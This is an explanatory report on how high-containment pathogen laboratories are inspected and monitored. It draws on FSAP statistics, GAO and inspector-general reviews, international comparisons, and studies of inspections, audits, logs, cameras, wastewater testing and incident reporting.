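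The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) aims to send its final inspection report within 30 business days. The laboratory then has 30 business days to respond and 14 to dispute a finding. In 2025 FSAP issued 164 final reports, 88% of them on time, in an average of 19 business days. Nineteen of the 20 late reports followed a lapse in federal funding that limited the program's work from October 1 to November 12. Every report was on time in each of the previous three years, whereas in 2016 CDC was late with about 27% of its reports and took 224 business days to send one of them.

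Seven of the 164 reports concerned visits in 2024, and the total does not include 12 reports on visits in December 2025 that were still pending at the end of the year. If each inspection produces one report, FSAP made about 169 inspections in 2025, down from 196 the year before. Two findings in 2025 were urgent enough for FSAP to demand immediate action.

### Problems that laboratories miss in their own inspections

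The most direct evidence on what outside inspectors add comes from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), who compared CDC's findings with those of the laboratories' own yearly inspections. *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) examined 21 laboratories from 2013 to 2015 and surveyed 24 CDC inspectors.

Eighteen of the 21 had inspected themselves every year, as the rules require. One had not done so at all because its previous Responsible Official did not understand the duty. CDC recorded 55 departures there in a single visit. Another had, in one year, inspected only the room where it stored its agents and not the two laboratories where staff used them. CDC recorded 98 departures there over several visits. The median for CDC's renewal inspections in those years was 13 departures.

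Even laboratories that inspected themselves found problems in far fewer areas than CDC did. HHS OIG sorted the findings under ten headings in the regulations, such as biosafety, security and training. On average, CDC found problems under five headings and the laboratories found them under about one. No laboratory found a problem under a heading where CDC found none.

Timing explains part of the gap. Of the 20 laboratories with a self-inspection to compare, six carried it out after CDC's visit, when they might already have fixed the problems. The other 14 inspected themselves before CDC did, by about three months on average, and still missed problems. The ratio of five to one is only a rough guide, because HHS OIG did not choose the laboratories at random and counted headings rather than individual problems. But earlier outside audits of 15 universities support the same conclusion. All 15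 had appointed a Responsible Official, yet 11 had weaknesses in at least one other control, such as inventory records or access restrictions, according to the *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations*.

Some CDC inspectors attributed the problem to laboratories treating self-inspection as an administrative burden, while others pointed to the limits of self-policing and a reluctance to write down bad results. The regulator was also partly to blame, because its guidance did not make clear which rules a self-inspection had to cover. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Annual Inspection Guidance* lists four subjects, beginning with how the laboratory implements its biosafety plan.

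An outside inspection therefore adds a good deal to a self-inspection. But this comparison covers departures from the regulations, many of which are gaps in documents. It doesn't show how often either group of inspectors noticed people working unsafely.

### Why few penalties are hard to interpret

FSAP did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. Two organizations were following corrective action plans, which set a timetable for fixing serious or repeated problems, and FSAP referred one organization for possible civil penalties. These figures are consistent with well-run laboratories, but also with a regulator that misses most problems.

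A regulator can't tell much from the number of penalties it issues unless it also knows what share of violations its inspectors miss. Suppose inspectors visit 200 laboratories. If 2% of the laboratories have a violation serious enough for a suspension and inspectors detect half of these violations, they find two. If 20% have such a violation and inspectors detect one in 20, they also find two, even though serious violations are ten times as common.

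The number of suspensions also depends on how willing regulators are to punish. In its 2015 review of its own half of the program, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, CDC acknowledged that its enforcement options were limited and hard to match to the seriousness of a finding. Negotiated corrective action plans resolved most violations. Negotiation may be good policy, since a laboratory that expects help has less reason to hide a problem, but it makes a count of suspensions an even weaker measure of safety.

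Oversight of federal laboratories may be less independent, because the regulator belongs to the same government. The 2017 GAO evaluation found that FSAP had suspended or revoked ten registrations since 2003, only one of them federal. This is weak evidence of leniency, since federal organizations make up only about 13% of those registered today. The stronger evidence is that FSAP referred various laboratories to the health department's inspector general after failed inactivations, but not the department's own laboratories after two such incidents in 2014. The inspector general had also decided not to fine federal laboratories, partly because the money would only move from one part of the government to another.

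### GAO's evaluation of the program

GAO judged FSAP against five elements of effective oversight that it had previously applied to industries where accidents are rare but very harmful, such as nuclear power. It convened 18 experts for two days and interviewed officials, inspectors and representatives of 18 registered laboratories. GAO concluded that the program fell short on all five elements, and it made 11 recommendations. The health and agriculture departments agreed with all 11, which GAO has since closed as implemented.

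| Element | What GAO found in 2017 | What FSAP did |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from those it oversees | CDC and APHIS both owned laboratories that the program regulated | Made each agency lead inspections of the other's laboratories; commissioned an outside review in 2019 |
| Ability to perform reviews | Full access to laboratories, but no formal assessment of which activities were most dangerous | Began to schedule inspections by risk score |
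| Technical expertise | Well-qualified inspectors, but heavy workloads and gaps in training | Created joint courses for new and experienced inspectors |
| Transparency | Little information shared on incidents and violations, even with other registered laboratories | Decided to share common violations, equipment failures and good practices |
| Enforcement authority | Clear powers, used inconsistently | Wrote guidance that links the severity of a violation to the response |

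Inspections were not always independent, partly because the two agencies did not consistently follow their own agreement. In March 2015 they agreed that CDC would lead inspections of laboratories owned by the agriculture department. APHIS, which is part of that department, still led at least three of those inspections later that year, and its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. Because of the shortage of expertise, APHIS also had a security specialist inspecting ventilation systems at one point.

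The most important criticism for daily practice, made by many of the experts and laboratory representatives, was that inspectors spent too long counting vials and checking them against inventories. The experts argued that this does little to prevent theft, because a thief could take a small sample from a vial, leaving the count unchanged, and grow more. Some laboratories also complained about lengthy checks that "Rob" in one record matched "Robert" in another. Nobody had reported a theft since reporting became mandatory in 2003, whereas the well-known failures of recent years had all been failures of safety.

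Some experts thought FSAP had put too little effort into verifying that laboratories' procedures were safe and effective, and that this might have contributed to the releases of 2014 and 2015. The program held that it does not validate or verify procedures because that is the laboratory's responsibility. The laboratory does know its own work best, and a team that visits for a week could not repeat every experiment. But under this policy, the evidence that a procedure works still comes from the laboratory, even after an inspection.

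Senior APHIS officials gave GAO several reasons for the emphasis on security. Congress had created the program in response to terrorism, and the officials did not want to dictate biosafety methods to laboratories with different needs. They also said that security is much easier to inspect. An inspector can quickly see whether a door has a lock, but measuring whether staff carry out procedures safely is harder. This suggests that a laboratory's inspection results, like its own reports, will be better evidence of its physical features than of how safely its staff work.

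FSAP's response to this part of the evaluation is weaker than its "implemented" status suggests. GAO had recommended that the program identify the riskiest laboratory activities and focus its inspections on them. FSAP instead scored whole laboratories. It can use the scores to decide where to send inspectors and how often, but not to decide how they should divide their time once there, such as spending less on the freezer inventory and more on watching someone inject an animal.

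Sandia's review for the program, as summarized in *What IS risk assessment?* (Burnett, 2019), also found that both laboratories and inspectors tended to follow checklists instead of using risk assessments to make decisions. Laboratories often wrote the risk assessment afterwards, to justify precautions they had already chosen. CDC's own review recorded complaints that inspectors varied in skill and approach, and a fixed checklist does make them more consistent. But people can answer items about equipment and documents far more consistently than items about behavior, so an effort to reduce variation can easily favor equipment and documents.

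According to the preliminary findings from 2016, inspectors did not accept training as proof that a laboratory had controlled a risk. They were right not to, because a training record shows so little. They had also learned a great deal about good and bad practice from visiting so many laboratories, but the program was not sharing that knowledge. The program later decided to publish common violations and good practices, which should help.

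### Britain and Canada

GAO compared FSAP with regulators in Britain and Canada, which put less effort into inventories and more into biosafety. Their inspectors do not count vials at every visit, because officials had not found strict inventory rules effective in reducing biosafety risks. British inspectors examine a sample of a laboratory's safety measures to assess whether the laboratory could limit the consequences of an accident. Canadian laboratories must be able to identify a missing vial, but they design their own tracking systems according to the risk.

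| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the system | Terrorism and the illegal purchase of plague bacteria | A smallpox outbreak in 1978 | The SARS outbreak of 2003 |
| Independence | Regulator's parent agencies own some laboratories | Separate agency with no laboratories of its own among those it inspects | Regulator in the same ministry as some laboratories |
| Scope | Listed select agents only | All hazardous pathogens | All pathogens that need level 2 or above |
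| BSL-4 inspections | Yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| BSL-3 inspections | At least twice in a three-year cycle | According to risk | Aims for at least one every three years |

Canada's minimum inspection frequency for BSL-3 laboratories is lower than the American one. The two systems therefore differ mainly in what inspectors look for and which laboratories they cover, not in how often they visit. Canada also leaves much of the responsibility with laboratory staff, on the grounds that they are most at risk. Inspectors there verify that the laboratory has identified its risks and taken appropriate steps. This is sensible, but it again relies on the laboratory's account of its own hazards.

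Canada and Britain can both prosecute serious violations. In Canada the maximum sentence is ten years in prison, but prosecutors generally cannot use what a person reports about an exposure or release against that person unless it was false or misleading. British regulators cannot prosecute or fine other government bodies, so Britain, like the United States, has difficulty punishing public laboratories.

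Britain's regulator, the HSE, is more open and publishes information on licenses, enforcement and prosecutions. GAO described these approaches but did not test whether they lead to safer work. The Northern Irish institute that tested samples at the wrong containment level is a reason for caution, although the HSE only advised there and a local department issued the license.

The largest contrast GAO described was with commercial nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at least two resident inspectors at every plant, where they visit control rooms, read logbooks and watch tests and repairs every day. FSAP would need at least 460 inspectors to do the same for 230 organizations, but in 2017 it had 62 inspector positions, some of them vacant. Resident inspectors might be affordable for the handful of BSL-4 sites, but most laboratories will still operate nearly all the time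 without an inspector on site.

### What happened when researchers changed who paid the auditor

No one has run a controlled experiment on inspections of high-containment laboratories. Researchers have run such experiments in other industries, and the clearest result is about auditors' incentives.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of the measurements, and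 in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to plants under the usual system. This average improvement was modest, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits.

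FSAP's inspectors are government employees, so laboratories do not choose or pay them. The result applies more directly to the evidence that inspectors read, because a laboratory chooses the people who carry out its yearly self-inspection and usually pays the contractors who certify its safety cabinets and filters. A regulator could assign some of these contractors at random, or send a second one to repeat a few tests, at little cost.

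The Gujarat method would be harder to apply to researchers' conduct. A second team could measure the same chimney soon after the auditor did, but an inspector cannot observe again how a researcher handled a culture. The experiment also introduced several changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

### Do inspections make work safer?

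An inspection may also prevent accidents by prompting an employer to fix hazards. This effect is hard to study because regulators tend to inspect dangerous workplaces, so inspected workplaces can have more injuries than others even if inspections prevent some. California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random within high-hazard industries.

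*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injury claims fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no harm to employment, sales or the companies' survival. They measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, so the result does not depend on the inspectors' opinion of whether safety had improved.

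This is good evidence that an ordinary inspection by government staff can change what happens afterwards. One more visit would probably have less effect on a select agent laboratory, since FSAP already visits these laboratories regularly and many of the easy improvements may already have been made. The hazards also differ. Factory inspectors can see an unguarded saw, whereas much of the danger in a laboratory comes from brief lapses of technique.

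A similar effect would also be very hard to detect in laboratories. FSAP received 273 reports of releases in 2024, but only 83 came from the registered organizations that it inspects. A 9.4% reduction in those 83 would prevent about eight releases. Their yearly total has ranged from 63 to 87 since 2020, so a drop of eight would not stand out from normal variation. Better inspections might even raise the count at first by encouraging staff to report more.

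### Do surprise visits reveal more?

American hospitals offer a natural test of how people behave during an inspection. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, inspects them without notice, usually for about a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these inspections with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using data on about 1.7 million admissions at 1,984 hospitals.

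Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points. It was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality was 5.93% during inspections and 6.41% in other weeks. The researchers could not identify what staff did differently, but the number of admissions did not change noticeably, and mortality rose again once the inspectors left. The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while inspectors were in the building, and that the inspectors therefore saw better care than patients normally received.

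The effect is small, and deaths are a crude measure of care, but the result fits the earlier findings on hand hygiene under open observation. It also shows a limit of surprise visits, which prevent weeks of preparation but still let staff change their behavior as soon as they hear that the inspectors have come.

A Danish trial suggests that surprise may matter less than one would expect. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors checked 113 indicators of quality and safety. They found slightly less non-compliance in the unannounced inspections, but the difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The estimate was precise enough to make a large advantage for unannounced inspections unlikely.

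There is still a case for inspecting laboratories without notice. Many hospital standards concern policies and systems that take months to change, so inspectors see much the same thing whether or not they give notice. Notice may matter more for problems that staff can fix in a day or two, such as out-of-date records or misplaced equipment. It may matter most for the work itself, because a laboratory with several months' notice can schedule its riskiest experiments for another week, while a hospital cannot postpone treating most of its patients.

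Even on the morning of a visit, staff have time to put an experiment away, because inspectors need escorts, protective equipment and sometimes proof of vaccination before they can enter. At BSL-4, staff would also recognize an inspector as an outsider, even in a pressurized suit. Inspectors may therefore see a safe laboratory where little work is under way.

FSAP could measure how much advance notice matters at the laboratories it inspects without making any extra visits. It carried out about 100 verification inspections in 2023, and its rules already allow it to announce them or not. If it decided at random which inspections to announce and compared the number and severity of the findings, two or three years of ordinary inspections would show whether unannounced visits find problems that announced ones miss. It could also have inspectors record whether anyone was handling a pathogen during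 the visit, since a clean result may only mean that no one was working at the time.

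## What other ways of checking daily practice have been proposed?

Government inspectors are present on only about 1% of a laboratory's working days, so most of the alternatives try to collect evidence about the other days. A laboratory can have a colleague watch the work, keep machine records of it, or test sewage and blood for traces of an escaped pathogen. It can also give staff easier ways to report what they saw. Several of these methods are already in use, but there is little evidence on whether they make high-containment work safer.

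### Internal audits that include watching people work

In an internal audit, an organization checks itself against criteria it has set in advance, using auditors who do not run the work under review. ISO 35001, a 2019 international standard for managing biological risks in laboratories, calls for such audits at planned intervals. CDC's *Internal Audit Program Overview for Laboratory Biorisk Management Systems* (2026) explains how to carry them out. It is advisory and, according to its disclaimer, does not represent the agency's official position.

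The auditor reads the procedures and training records, interviews staff, and then walks through the laboratory to see how people work. Each source can expose a weakness in the others. In one of the guide's examples, auditors find spill kits where they should be, but some staff cannot recall all the steps for cleaning up a spill, so the auditors go back to the training records to find out why. Checking only the kits and records would have found nothing wrong.

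The guide suggests auditing high-risk processes every six months, medium-risk ones every year and low-risk ones every two years. Auditors can compare one process, such as keeping training records, across many departments, or follow a single process in depth, such as the handling of a specimen from storage to disposal. The second approach is better for studying practice because the auditor has to see how one step leads to the next.

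However, the guide's examples of how to grade findings treat paperwork failures as more serious than lapses in practice. Failing to complete a written risk assessment by the end of the year is a major nonconformity, and missing training records are a minor one. If staff forget part of the spill procedure, or wear protective equipment inconsistently in low-risk areas, the finding is only an "observation", which does not require a corrective action plan. A laboratory that copied these examples would put more pressure on managers to complete records than to correct unsafe habits.

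*Monitoring and Measuring Performance* (2024), a policy of the University of Auckland in New Zealand, provides for checks on laboratories' self-inspections. Laboratory staff inspect their rooms every month, and managers examine selected topics in more depth twice a year. Managers can also visit unannounced to confirm that the monthly inspections are taking place and that the inspectors are applying the right standard. The policy counts direct observation of practice as a form of verification, but the example checklist, which is for lower-containment laboratories, begins with physical conditions such as soap, wall surfaces, ceiling tiles and floors rather than with practice.

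Internal audits require little besides staff time, but they are easy to weaken. CDC advises telling staff the schedule in advance so that they are prepared, which also gives them time to tidy up. An auditor from another department still has the same employer and may not want to embarrass a colleague. Auckland allows a manager from another facility to do the audit, and neighboring universities could go further by exchanging auditors. A regulator would also need to see the auditors' original notes, because a summary written by the laboratory would itself be a form of compliance reporting.

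### Drills and blind tests

A drill tests whether people can carry out a procedure, but they usually know it is coming. A manager could get better evidence by setting off the airflow alarm without warning, when nobody has an open culture, and recording who stops work, carries on or calls for help. This would test the human response, which Ritterson and Casagrande estimated to be far less reliable than the fan. However, surprise drills interrupt experiments, and staff who have too many may start to assume a real alarm is another test.

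Blind tests go further because staff do not know they are being tested. Kim and colleagues slipped dummy samples into the routine work of clinical laboratories and looked for spills afterwards. A regulator could use the same method to study open-bench work with unidentified organisms, the main source of releases in unregistered laboratories. For example, it could send a hospital a harmless relative of *Brucella* and check whether staff move the culture to a safety cabinet once it looks suspicious.

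Blind tests would be harder to run in high containment, where staff must account for every vial and an unexplained one could set off an investigation. Someone in management would have to know about the test and might warn the staff. Unusual labels or paperwork could also reveal the test.

The samples must be harmless, because the people who receive them will treat them as routine. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* (Schrauder, Schweiger and colleagues, 2006) describes how a program meant to improve the quality of laboratory work exposed staff to live H2N2 influenza virus. A contractor for the College of American Pathologists had sent samples containing the virus to 3,748 laboratories to test how well they could identify influenza. H2N2 had not spread among people since 1968, so younger people had never encountered it.

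### Door, pressure and equipment logs

Many laboratories already have electronic records of who opened a door, how strong the suction was and when a centrifuge ran. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, proposes using AI to search these records for unusual patterns. The software might flag someone removing samples from a freezer more often than usual, or a team using chemicals that its approved experiment does not require. It would show a person which records to examine, but would not determine whether anyone had broken a rule.

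Logs are strongest as evidence that equipment works, since they cover every hour instead of one test day. An investigator can also combine them to learn how people worked. Suppose the centrifuge log shows that someone opened the lid after a run at 3:10 p.m., but the safety cabinet's fan was off until 4 p.m. That person cannot have opened the lid inside a working cabinet. Similarly, a person who passes through the exit five seconds after leaving the bench has not washed their hands properly. But a running fan does not prove that anyone was using the cabinet, so a worker could make the log look compliant by leaving the fan on all day. Staff can also hold a door open for a colleague, who then does not appear in the access records.

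Automated searches may also produce many false alarms. Suppose a system reviews 10,000 events a year, of which 20 are unsafe. If it flags 90% of the unsafe events and 2% of the safe ones, it will produce 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. About 11 of every 12 alerts would be false, and a biosafety officer who has to check them all may soon stop looking carefully.

Drug manufacturers already use similar software to monitor production, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that public sources do not systematically document its use in laboratories. Several of their examples are software companies' descriptions of their own products. *Laboratory information management system for the biosafety laboratory* reports that standard record-keeping software lacks functions to improve safety, so a laboratory might have to pay for a new system or connect several old ones. The laboratory would then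 hold a minute-by-minute record of its employees' movements, which could be useful to a thief.

### Cryptographic timestamps

Anyone who relies on a log also needs to know whether someone has changed it. A commenter on an online forum proposed that BSL-4 laboratories publish cryptographic timestamps of all their records. Each day, a laboratory would run its log through a mathematical function that produces a short code, called a hash, and publish the hash. Changing the log would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the log from the hash.

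In a simplified example, suppose a laboratory measures the suction in a room four times on Monday and records 38, 37, 9 and 36 pascals. The third reading is dangerously low. To make the fingerprint, the laboratory multiplies the first reading by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, and adds the results to get 283. It then divides by 97 and publishes the remainder, 89, that evening.

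A month later a worker falls ill, and someone changes the 9 to 37 to hide the loss of suction. An inspector asks for the log and repeats the calculation. The total is now 367 and the remainder 76, which does not match the published number, so the inspector knows the log has changed.

A forger can defeat this toy rule by also changing the first two readings to 41 and 42, which makes the remainder 89 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code, and no one knows a practical way to find a second log with the same code. The laboratory should also add a long secret random number to each log before making the code. Without it, an outsider could work out Monday's readings by trying every combination. If each reading lies between 0 and 50, there are fewer than seven million combinations, which a computer can test in seconds.

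The method could have helped at Texas A&M, where the report on the *Brucella* infection had a doubtful date. A code published on that date would have proved that a report existed then and exposed any later changes. The method also eases the conflict between openness and security, because the public can see the codes while the records stay confidential.

But a timestamp shows only that a record has not changed since the laboratory published the record's code, not that the record was true. If a faulty gauge reads 38 pascals in a room without suction, or a technician writes that she used the cabinet when she did not, the false entry will still match its code. Timestamps are therefore most useful for automatic records, which staff would otherwise find easier to alter later than to falsify as they are made. The laboratory must also publish the codes on a fixed schedule, or it could wait until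 it knew which version of events it preferred.

The calculation takes very little computing power. Smith and colleagues discuss storing such codes on a distributed ledger, a shared database that no single participant controls. They point out that Maersk and IBM closed a shipping platform built on this technology because too few companies joined. Laboratories could start more simply by emailing the codes to their regulator each day. Posting the codes publicly would add protection if people feared the regulator might help with a cover-up, the concern raised in the forum comment.

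### Cameras that check protective equipment

The most relevant trial of cameras took place in Taiwan. In *Enhancing safety with an AI-empowered assessment and monitoring system for BSL-3 facilities*, Fan, Hsu and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built that photographs people from the front and back before they enter a BSL-3 laboratory. It checks for items such as a hood, two layers of gloves, shoe covers and a respirator with its air tube connected. If everything is in place, the screen displays "Allowed to enter". Otherwise the person has to fix the problem and try again. The check takes about 10 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds per person when two colleagues check each other.

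The system recognized protective equipment well, although the paper gives its precision as 97.5% in one place and 95% in another. It also recognized five common mistakes, including a tilted respirator and untied shoe covers. This is much better evidence of conduct than a certificate stating that the laboratory owns respirators. But the check covers only the moment of entry, and a person could loosen the hood later. The system also had not learned to recognize a torn glove or a worker who looks unwell, which a colleague might notice. Adding the camera to the human check would be safer than replacing the human check.

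A second camera monitored people inside the laboratory. It alerted administrators when someone entered a marked zone and either opened the refrigerator that held pathogens or pressed the button on the centrifuge. In validation tests it recognized these two actions 94% and 92% of the time. Both are normal parts of the work, so an alert does not show that anyone acted unsafely. The system would not have caught the researcher who opened her centrifuge on the open bench unless its designers had also trained it to recognize an open lid in the wrong place.

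Fan and colleagues conclude that their system significantly reduces the risk of exposure, but they measured how well it recognized images, not how many exposures occurred. There is some reason to expect such a system to affect behavior. *Development of YOLOv5-Based Real-Time Smart Monitoring System for Increasing Lab Safety Awareness*, a paper on cameras in teaching laboratories, cites earlier research in which academic researchers complied better with protective equipment rules when someone monitored them.

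Automatic monitoring may also measure daily practice more accurately than a visitor does. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a review of hospital research, cites a study in which human observers recorded three times as much compliance as an automatic system. Staff probably behaved better in front of the observers, but the two methods may also have counted different things. According to the review, only human observers can check all five of the moments when staff should clean their hands.

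The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. The Taiwanese system stores each photograph with the time, so administrators can match it to the door records and identify the person. That helps if they need to trace an infection, but they could also use the records to discipline employees. *Chemist Eye* (2025), a camera system at a chemistry laboratory in Liverpool, displays workers on a map as anonymous figures. A figure is gray if the system detects protective equipment, yellow if it does not, and red if there may have been an accident. Even so, the paper warns that data protection law may affect whether some countries adopt such systems. A regulator would need only anonymous data to measure how often a laboratory follows a rule.

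### Testing wastewater, blood and surfaces

Biological sampling means testing for the pathogen in places where it should not be. It does not depend on anyone noticing or admitting to an accident. The best example comes from the Netherlands.

The world has nearly eradicated wild poliovirus, so the few facilities that still need it must contain it strictly. Since 2020, Dutch authorities have ordered routine tests of wastewater from every such facility in the country. On November 15, 2022, a sample from a site in Bilthoven contained live poliovirus. *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2023) describes how investigators traced it. The virus closely matched a strain that the facility used but had two or three mutations, which suggested that it had been multiplying in a person. Investigators tested all 51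 employees with access to the strain and found one infected. This person was fully vaccinated, had no symptoms and had not reported an accident. No one else caught the virus.

Every other method in this section might have missed this breach, because there was no known incident to report and no illness to investigate. The case also shows why early knowledge matters. When wild poliovirus spilled at a Dutch vaccine plant in 2017, staff knew immediately, and four days later doctors found that one of the two exposed workers was infected (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2017, *Response to a wild poliovirus type 2 (WPV2)-shedding event following accidental exposure*). In 2022, 23 days passed between the positive sewage sample and the employee's isolation.

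A negative wastewater sample is weaker evidence than a positive one. Another sample from the same site on December 6, 2022 contained no live virus, although the employee was still shedding it. The laboratory tested samples every three weeks, so it could also have missed a shorter infection. Polio is unusually well suited to wastewater testing because infected people shed the virus in their stool and it hardly circulates elsewhere. It would reveal much less about an infection that stays in the lungs or one that is common in the surrounding town.

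The infected employee agreed to spend 33 days, including Christmas and New Year, in a residence provided by the facility because too few people in the employee's home area were vaccinated. Visitors could not come inside, but the employee could meet people outdoors without touching them. Workers who fear this kind of isolation may be less willing to give samples. Employers can reduce that fear by providing pay, housing and support, and this facility provided housing and psychological care.

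Blood tests can also reveal exposures, because the body makes antibodies against many pathogens even when a person never feels ill. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that routine blood testing of laboratory workers has found past infections not linked to any known accident.

Blood test results can be hard to interpret. Richardson, Elrod and colleagues (2025), in *Occupational Laboratory Exposures to Burkholderia pseudomallei in the United States*, analyzed CDC blood tests of 855 people after laboratory exposures to the bacterium that causes melioidosis, a serious infection. They found antibodies in 105 people, or 12%, but only five had the fourfold rise in antibodies that suggests a recent infection. None of the 356 people whose symptoms CDC could follow had become ill. Some of the 105 may have been exposed to the bacterium years before, and others may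 have had false positive results. A laboratory could distinguish old exposures from new ones by storing a blood sample from each worker's first day, to compare with later samples. It would need rules on who may test the stored sample and what happens to a worker whose result is positive.

Swabbing surfaces for traces of virus is less intrusive, but it gives weaker evidence of safe practice. *Good laboratory practices guarantee biosafety in the Sierra Leone-China friendship biosafety laboratory* describes a BSL-3 laboratory that tested 913 specimens during the Ebola epidemic in 2015, 44 of which contained the virus. Staff swabbed surfaces including benches, safety cabinets and the centrifuge, and found no virus. The rules required this check every two months, so the team did it once, at the end of its mission. The result is reassuring, but it could reflect either careful work or thorough cleaning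 before the test.

Clean surfaces do not rule out infected staff either. *Comprehensive Analyses of SARS-CoV-2 Transmission in a Public Health Virology Laboratory* reports that when people at the laboratory caught COVID-19, all surface swabs were negative. Blood tests of all 56 staff then found three more people with both types of antibody measured. Those three may have caught the virus outside work, and neither the swabs nor the blood tests could show whether they had.

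### Near-miss registries and whistleblowers

Staff see much more than sensors do, and a near-miss registry lets them report problems before anyone is hurt. The best-known model is in American aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what nearly went wrong, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, unless they involve an accident or a crime. NASA's role matters because it has no power to punish the people who send reports.

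NIH has proposed a similar system for laboratories. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) reports that existing systems often fail to capture near misses, and suggests standard templates for sharing them between institutions. Near-miss reports could show which procedures fail in practice and where people take shortcuts, but not how often, because staff choose what to report.

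Confidentiality would also be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of American BSL-4 laboratories. An account of a torn suit during work with an infected monkey could identify the laboratory, and perhaps the worker, even without names. The registry might have to delay publication or combine several cases, which would make the lessons less specific.

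Whistleblower protection is for people who have tried the normal channels or do not trust them. US law already bars federal contractors and grant recipients from retaliating against employees who report a substantial danger to public health connected with the contract or grant. This covers many university laboratories. But retaliation can be hard to prove, especially when the employee is a junior researcher. A supervisor can let a short contract expire or write a lukewarm reference without giving a reason.

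A whistleblower can reveal a failure that no checklist covers, as the allegations at Rocky Mountain Laboratories illustrate. But allegations may be mistaken or incomplete, so someone independent has to investigate them. People also do not report what seems normal to them, and bird flu testing apparently seemed normal to staff at the institute in Stormont.

Biosafety officers may need protection too. At a meeting that Gillum and Vogel held in Arizona in March 2026, participants said that raising concerns could damage their relationships and reduce their influence. As a result, some warnings came late, in softer language or not at all.

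### Accreditation and an independent agency

In accreditation, an outside body judges a laboratory against a published standard. Its value depends on what the standard covers, as the Stormont case showed. A scheme based on ISO 35001 would be more relevant, but that standard mainly covers how an organization manages risk. An accreditor could, without watching many people work, confirm that a laboratory audits itself and corrects its mistakes. If the laboratory also chooses and pays the accreditor, the accreditor has the same incentive that led Gujarat's auditors to report false pollution readings.

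Under a stricter system, polio facilities may keep working with live virus only if a national authority certifies that their work is essential and that they meet the World Health Organization's containment rules. The Netherlands added wastewater tests to this system, and Duizer and colleagues recommend that other countries do the same. This is a good model for accreditation elsewhere because it combines a judgment about the facility's arrangements with a regular test of whether they work.

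Some reformers want the United States to create an independent biosafety agency. The case for it is strong because a single agency could close gaps between current rules, collect comparable data on accidents and hours worked, and investigate serious incidents without having to investigate its own parent department.

The Risky Research Review Act, a bill that Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2025, would set up an independent board to decide whether the federal government may fund high-risk life sciences research. This would add a review before the work begins but no check on how people carry it out.

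Gillum and Vogel argue that decisions already rest too much with officials far from the laboratory, who rely on standardized reports and checklists that miss workarounds. Several bodies may also review the same research and reach conflicting conclusions. A new independent agency could make both problems worse if it added another layer of forms. Independence makes a regulator more willing to act on what it finds, but the regulator still needs a way to find out what happens in the laboratory.

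### Does heavier monitoring encourage concealment?

Many of these methods could lead people to protect themselves instead of working more safely. A researcher who fears being filmed may do an awkward step off camera. A manager who has to explain every unusual log entry may choose procedures that produce fewer of them. Gillum and Vogel describe a similar shift in American biosafety. When rules are unclear and reviewers may later judge a decision by a stricter standard, institutions choose what they can defend, even if another choice would reduce the risk more. Fear for their reputation can also lead researchers to avoid the biosafety office until late in a project.

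People who emphasize safety culture, meaning the shared habits and attitudes that lead staff to take precautions and speak up, argue that oversight should make it easier to be honest. Gillum and Vogel want biosafety staff to join projects at the design stage, have the authority to stop unsafe work, and be able to raise concerns without risking their careers. They do not want less oversight, and they would also reassess the risk when the work changes, such as when a team scales up an experiment, because much of the danger arises between formal reviews. They warn that appeals for a better culture achieve little unless the institution changes who reports to whom and who can make decisions.

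This account of how compliance can go wrong is persuasive, but the evidence comes largely from surveys, interviews and meetings with biosafety professionals, who would gain authority under the proposals. According to the white paper, there is no empirical baseline for what people do in their daily laboratory work. Without one, nobody can tell whether a laboratory that invests in culture becomes safer than one that invests in cameras. An outsider would also struggle to verify a good culture, because a laboratory's statement that its staff feel free to speak up is even harder to check than a training record.

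The evidence on simple precautions gives some support to monitoring. Hospital staff cleaned their hands more often when observed, and doing so was about as easy as avoiding the observer. People are more likely to conceal something when admitting it could harm them and hiding it is easy, as with a needle stick that nobody else saw. This suggests using cameras and sensors for routine precautions, preferably with anonymous results, and protected reporting for accidents and mistakes.

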